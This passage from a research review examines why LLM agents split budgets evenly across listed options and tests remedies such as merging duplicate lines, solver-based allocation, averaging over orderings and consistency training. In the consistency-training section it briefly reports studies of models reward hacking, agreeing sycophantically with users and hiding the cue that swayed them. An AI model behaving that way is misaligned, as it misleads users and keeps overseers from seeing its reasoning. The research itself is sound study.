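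This rules out one simple explanation, that an uncertain model spreads probability evenly over possible words and therefore splits money evenly between options. Equal splitting could still be a fallback, because a model can write "25, 25, 25, 25" even if it assigns very uneven probabilities to the possible numbers. A request to divide a budget also contains plenty of context, even when it gives little information about the options.

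Word frequency could still produce some equal splits because, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, "50/50" is a common phrase. There is no such phrase for equal shares among seven options. If frequency is the cause, agents should often split equally between two poorly described options but do so far less often among seven. A general rule of treating unknown options alike should produce equal splits in both cases.

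### Accurate estimates and inconsistent choices

An agent may also judge the options correctly but fail to act on its judgement. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found such a gap in eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

The models repeatedly chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 in 75% of rounds and a bad one in 25%, and the models had to work out from the payments which kind they had. A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's average payment is 10p − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when p is above 80%. Starting from even odds, one payment of $10 raises p to 75%, so the bond is still better. A second raises p to 90%, which makes the stock the better choice.

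Before each choice, the models saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what the picture brought to mind. The models were told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but positive pictures made them choose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often than negative ones did. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The models would have earned more by following those estimates.

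The order of the questions explains part of this gap. The models normally gave their estimates after choosing and seeing the payment. When Zheng asked for the estimate right after the picture, the pictures affected the estimates too. The effect on choices was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

The models picked one asset instead of dividing money, so the experiment didn't directly test equal splits. It does show that good estimates don't guarantee a good decision. An agent could correctly report that one channel brings in three times as many customers per pound as another and still give each half the budget. Asking the agent for its estimates alongside the split would show whether the mistake lies in the estimates or in how the agent uses them to divide the budget.

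Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented text. Copies trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on negative news. Restaurant reviews had a smaller effect in the same direction (51% after positive reviews, 42% after negative ones). Training on one subject can therefore change decisions about another, so training a model to treat people even-handedly might also affect how it divides money among advertising channels.

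### Biases before and after later training

Studies of other biases disagree about the effect of later training. According to a summary in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), one team found that biases in early GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, while another found that instruction tuning introduced biases the base model didn't have.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with versions that had received later training. The base models predicted people's choices better in games with several rounds of bargaining or persuasion, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The later versions predicted better in one-off games and choices between lotteries, where people tend to behave more as theory recommends. Later training therefore seems to move models' predictions towards what theory recommends.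 The study didn't measure the models' own choices, but if later training has the same effect on their allocations, it should reduce equal splits when one project is clearly better and increase them when people have equal claims.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* comes closest to the experiment needed to find the source of equal splitting. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases, but not equal splitting.

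Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly groups separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104, which is still a weak separation. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

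But the base models often showed little bias. The original instruction tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39 on one measure of how much beliefs distort logical judgements. So a bias can stay hidden until later training, even if pretraining largely determined which biases would appear.

### The same menus at every stage of training

To find the cause of equal splitting, a tester could give the same menus to three versions of one open model: the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model after training on human preferences. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so every version should receive a half-completed budget form to continue.

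The tester should also vary how much information the menu includes about the options, from names alone to a rough ranking to exact returns. Three training stages, three levels of information and two groupings of each menu make 18 combinations. Running 50 tasks in each combination, with 20 answers per task, would require 18,000 answers.

If λ is high when the menu gives only names but close to zero when it gives exact returns, the equal split is mainly a fallback for when the agent lacks information, and often a reasonable one. If λ is already high in the base model and stays high with exact returns, the model is more likely to be imitating its training text. Describing the same returns as investments in some tasks and as farm equipment in others would then help separate imitation of investment advice from imitation of people's choices in general. If λ rises mainly after preference training,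 and more for people than for advertising channels, training towards even-handedness is the best explanation. Comparing totals of 100 and 120 on menus with three options would show how much tidy numbers contribute, since only 120 divides into three equal whole numbers.

A rise in λ after instruction tuning would be harder to interpret, because the instruction data may have taught the habit or only brought out something the model learned in pretraining. To tell which, the tester could repeat Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, which swapped instruction data between two base models. If λ is high in both models when they are trained on one dataset and low in both when they are trained on the other, the habit comes from the instruction data. If λ depends on the base model, whichever dataset it is trained on, the habit comes from pretraining.

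## Correcting the split

A practitioner can correct an agent's splits without knowing what causes them, because most remedies change the list of options or the calculation, not the model. It makes sense to try the simplest remedies first and to stop once listing an option twice no longer changes how the agent divides the money.

### Fix the menu

The first step is to decide what counts as one option before the agent sees the list. That means merging lines for the same project or product and keeping the rest at the same level of detail, so that "bonds" doesn't appear beside four named share funds. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* points out that analysts have a lot of discretion in choosing which events they ask people to judge. Whoever sets up an agent has the same discretion over its options, and a written rule such as "one line per supplier" limits it.

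Giving each project one line takes almost no effort and makes the split consistent, but not correct. In the two-project task, where the best split is 90/10, an agent with a λ of 0.5 gives the better project 82.5 when that project has three lines and 57.5 when the other one does. With one line each, it gives the better project 70 every time and still loses 3.3% of the best possible return.

To merge lines, software also needs information about which ones belong together. Noh and colleagues note that this information is missing when a user or another program writes the options, as is normal for an agent shopping in an online marketplace. Matching product codes and warehouses will catch careless duplicates, but a determined seller can vary both.

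### Ask for estimates and compute the split

If the options have a measurable return, the agent can estimate it for each option at different levels of spending, and a program can calculate the split, as ZEBRA's solver did for computing budgets. Lines that belong to the same project still have to be grouped first, because a solver that treats three lines for the weaker project as three separate projects gives the better one 75 instead of 90.

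The estimates don't have to be very accurate. If the agent estimates that the better project returns 2.5√x when it really returns 3√x, the solver splits the budget 86/14, and the total return is only 0.2% below that of the best split. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen added random errors of about 50% to GPT-4o's estimates, and the average score fell by only 1.4 percentage points. But when errors of that size were correlated, the solver did no better than direct allocation.

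*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same approach on a different problem, sharing a limited number of attempts among many questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one question on each attempt and a 10% chance of solving another, and it has four attempts. Making two attempts at each question solves 0.94 questions on average. Giving each attempt to the question where it most raises the expected number solved puts three on the first and one on the second, which solves 0.975 on average. In the experiments, allocating attempts by the model's stated confidence and allocating them by a separately trained estimator both beat an equal split.

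A program also makes the amounts add up to the budget. According to *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026), models identify the pattern of the best allocation but make arithmetic errors that violate the budget. In its examples, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash overspent when dividing a fixed amount among 150 channels.

This remedy requires an extra call to the model, which costs money. In Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's main test with the tightest budget, estimating the curves cost about a third of the budget, but that budget was roughly one cent. For a £10,000 advertising budget, the cost is negligible. The remedy fails when people don't agree on what counts as the return, as with a charity's budget, and it is risky when small errors in the estimates produce extreme splits, as they did with Markowitz's method.

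### Repeat over several orders and groupings

When there is no return to calculate, the tester can ask the same question in several forms and combine the answers. Brucks and Toubia tested this in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025). They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. They asked each question in 32 versions, varying the order, the labels, the wording and whether the model had to explain its answer.

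GPT-4 chose whichever of the two sets came first 63% of the time, and "B" over "C" 74% of the time. The researchers then took the majority answer across all 32 versions of each question. They had filled the sets at random, so an unbiased model should pick each one about half the time. The majority answers picked one set 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1.

Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin flip would also be unbiased, so they checked accuracy too. In a follow-up with single words, they compared GPT-4's answers with a rough computer measure of similarity, and the combined answers were more accurate and less biased. Thirty-two prompts per decision is a lot, so they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels, which takes four prompts.

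Averaging corrects for grouping less well than for order. Swapping the order raises an option's share in one prompt and lowers it in the other, so the two effects roughly cancel. In the test's two fund menus, the agent put 42.5% in stocks when they filled one of the four lines and 67.5% when they filled three. The average is 55%, but the agent judged that stocks deserved 60%. Each answer was halfway between that judgement and an equal split across the lines. The equal splits gave stocks 25% and 75%, which average to 50%, so the average answer is halfway between 60% and 50%.

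To remove the remaining pull, we solve for λ, which is 0.5 here. Subtracting half of 50 from the average of 55 leaves 30, and dividing that by 1 − λ gives 60%. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu (2008) modelled people's probability judgements as a similar mix and used the model to look for ways to reduce partition dependence.

Dividing by 1 − λ also magnifies any error in the answers. The table assumes that the tester collects 20 answers per menu and that answers to the same menu have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, as GPT-5.2's recommended stock percentages did.

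| True λ | Average of the two menus | Corrected share | 95% margin on the corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 60% | ±2 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% | ±4 points |
| 0.9 | 51% | 60% | ±22 points |

The correction hardly matters when λ is 0.1, and it is useless when λ is 0.9 because the answers contain almost no judgement to recover. It helps most in between, if there are enough answers. When λ is 0.5 and there is only one answer per menu, the corrected share is typically off by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for the plain average.

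The correction is safe when the agent's answer on a third menu matches the formula's prediction (55% with stocks on two of the four lines) and the agent names a similar share for stocks when it sees no menu. If either check fails, the tester should report the range of answers and let a person decide.

### Several estimates in one answer

Asking for several estimates in a single reply looks like a way to repeat the question with fewer calls. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared a single estimate with a weighted average of five. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. The tasks covered five kinds of bias, but equal splitting was not one of them.

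The results depended on the model. In one task, Jhang told the models which outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. Only 11 of the 45 planned tests confirmed an effect, and some of the 45 measured a bias instead of comparing the two formats. None of the 11 concerned defaults or a preference for the status quo, the biases closest to following a menu.

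One reason is that the five estimates come from the same reply and influence each other, so they aren't independent. In a follow-up, prompts that asked for weights raised the average error by 2 to 4 points, while applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed it by less than 0.1. The added error therefore came from asking for the weights. Separate conversations cost more, but they avoid this problem.

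### Tell the model to decide rationally

An instruction adds only one sentence to the prompt, but the evidence that it works is weak. Telling models to think like a rational investor raised their share of rational answers by only about four percentage points. In Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's programming test, the score was slightly lower when GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step before dividing the budget, although the difference could be due to chance. Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order of the options, but it still chose the first one 64% of the time.

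*DARA* (2026), a system for spreading an advertising budget over time, includes a prompt that tells the model, "Do not resort to a naive and robust uniform allocation." The prompt also supplies past results and a procedure for moving a little money from periods with low rewards to periods with high ones until the rewards match. The procedure is probably more useful than the instruction because it tells the model where the money should go.

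Simply telling a model not to split resources equally can also make its results worse. In the question-answering job described earlier, an equal split was nearly the best available, and the controller got worse answers by moving a third of the budget away from it.

### Train for consistency

Retraining can teach a model to give matching answers to different groupings. Noh and colleagues did this with vision models. Accuracy didn't fall at any of the five model sizes, and training the smallest took 42 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The method would need adapting for agents that write out a budget, and customers who can't retrain the model they use can't apply it.

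If the training target is the agent's own answer to the menu with one stock line, the agent will learn to put 42.5% in stocks however the options are grouped. It will then pass any test of partition dependence, but its split will still be wrong. A split calculated from known returns, or the corrected 60%, is a safer target.

Consistency training can also strengthen other faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but increased sycophancy, where it agrees with a user's wrong answer. Africa and Mani suggest that the training weakens faults that change with the prompt and strengthens stable ones. If so, it might weaken equal splitting across lines,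 which changes with the grouping, but strengthen a habit of putting half in stocks regardless of the menu.

Training can also hide a fault, because standard methods match the whole response, which affects whether the model mentions the cue that swayed it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) proposes matching only how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour. In two open models, this reduced sycophancy about as much as a standard method and largely preserved their tendency to mention the cue. For a budget, the equivalent would be training only on the amounts, so the agent can still write that three lines looked like the same product.

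### Stay near an equal split until forecasts prove themselves

All these remedies assume that the agent's own judgement is worth recovering. It may not be in investing, where *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) instead pulls the model's portfolios towards equal weights.

Their agent keeps a memory of lessons from past decisions. For each new decision, it retrieves four lessons and writes eight draft portfolios, each using a different combination of them. All eight drafts face the same market, so comparing drafts with and without a lesson shows what it contributed. Agents that instead credit a lesson with the profit that followed mostly measure whether the market rose.

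The system then predicts which lessons will help on the next date and checks the prediction afterwards. It acts on these values only if they have ranked the lessons significantly better than chance over at least ten dates. Until then it holds a blend:

portfolio = q × equal split + (1 − q) × average draft

The equal split here includes any changes needed to meet the investor's limits. The weight q has the same role as λ, except that the designers chose it. It starts at 0.9. After each result, a program calculates how every possible q would have performed so far, subtracts a penalty for distance from 0.9, and picks the q with the best score. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past results, so q moves far from 0.9 only after enough evidence has built up.

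Wu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1-mini. On PortBench, the benchmark of about 100 assets, the portfolio the model chose without memory would need about 57% of its money moved to become an equal split. The average of the eight drafts would need 51% moved. The table shows each method's utility, which is the return after trading costs minus a penalty for risk.

| Method | PortBench, all prices shown (% a month) | PortBench, eight prices shown (% a month) | Four stocks and cash (hundredths of 1% a day) | Five asset classes (% a month) |
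|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.02 | 2.02 | 10.45 | 0.623 |
| MemTrial | 1.98 | 2.01 | 10.40 | 0.613 |
| Average of the eight drafts | 1.62 | 1.19 | 8.69 | 0.651 |
| Model without memory | 1.60 | 1.07 | 8.43 | 0.657 |

The drafts did clearly worse than an equal split in the first three columns. With all prices shown, slightly lower returns, higher trading costs and more risk contributed roughly equally to the shortfall. PortBench exaggerates the trading costs because every decision starts from an equal split, so any departure from it incurs a fee. But even without fees, the drafts trailed the equal split by 0.17 to 0.27 percentage points a month.

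The learned lessons contributed almost nothing in these markets. The system relied on them in at most 0.6% of decisions in the first three columns. Always holding the equal split in the remaining decisions would have done slightly better than the blend. When Wu and colleagues gave the same blend to the other model-based methods, all of them came within 1% of MemTrial there. In a simulation where some lessons did help, MemTrial learned to use them and earned 0.93% a month, compared with 0.79% for its cautious reference portfolio.

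These results come from short periods. None of the PortBench differences is statistically significant across its 20 test months, and the equal split's lead when all prices are shown depends on November 2024, when cryptocurrencies rose 129%. With five asset classes, the model without memory beat the equal split before its training cutoff and trailed it afterwards, although that change could also be due to chance.

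This suggests that an agent should move away from an equal split only as far as its tested forecasts justify. The rule applies when the returns are uncertain and the agent makes enough decisions to test its forecasts. When a task states the returns, the agent has no reason to wait. If it still gave the equal split a weight of q = 0.9 in the two-project task, a correct choice of 90/10 would become 54/46, and the agent would lose 8.8%. The rule also needs a sensible menu, because the equal split depends on which options are listed.

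### Checks after deployment

A correction can stop working when the model, the prompt or the menu changes, so the duplicate-option test is worth rerunning after each change. Fund A's total differs by 25λ points between the menus A, A, B, C and A, B, B, C. If answers vary as much as in the earlier table, λ can be estimated to within about 0.16 with 20 answers per menu and to within about 0.07 with 100. Detecting a λ of 0.1 would therefore take about 100 answers per menu, preferably spread over several tasks.

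Providers can also change a model's behaviour without the customer doing anything. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* gives the exact version and access date of all six models used, but still lists such changes as a limitation. Rerunning the test on a schedule, say once a month, would catch unannounced changes.

The agent's operator should also save the menu with every decision, exactly as the agent saw it, including the order of the lines and any duplicates the software merged. The log should include the prompt, the model version, the agent's estimates and the final amounts. If one supplier's share then rises from £2,250 to £3,500, the operator can see whether the supplier improved its offer or only gained two more lines on the menu.
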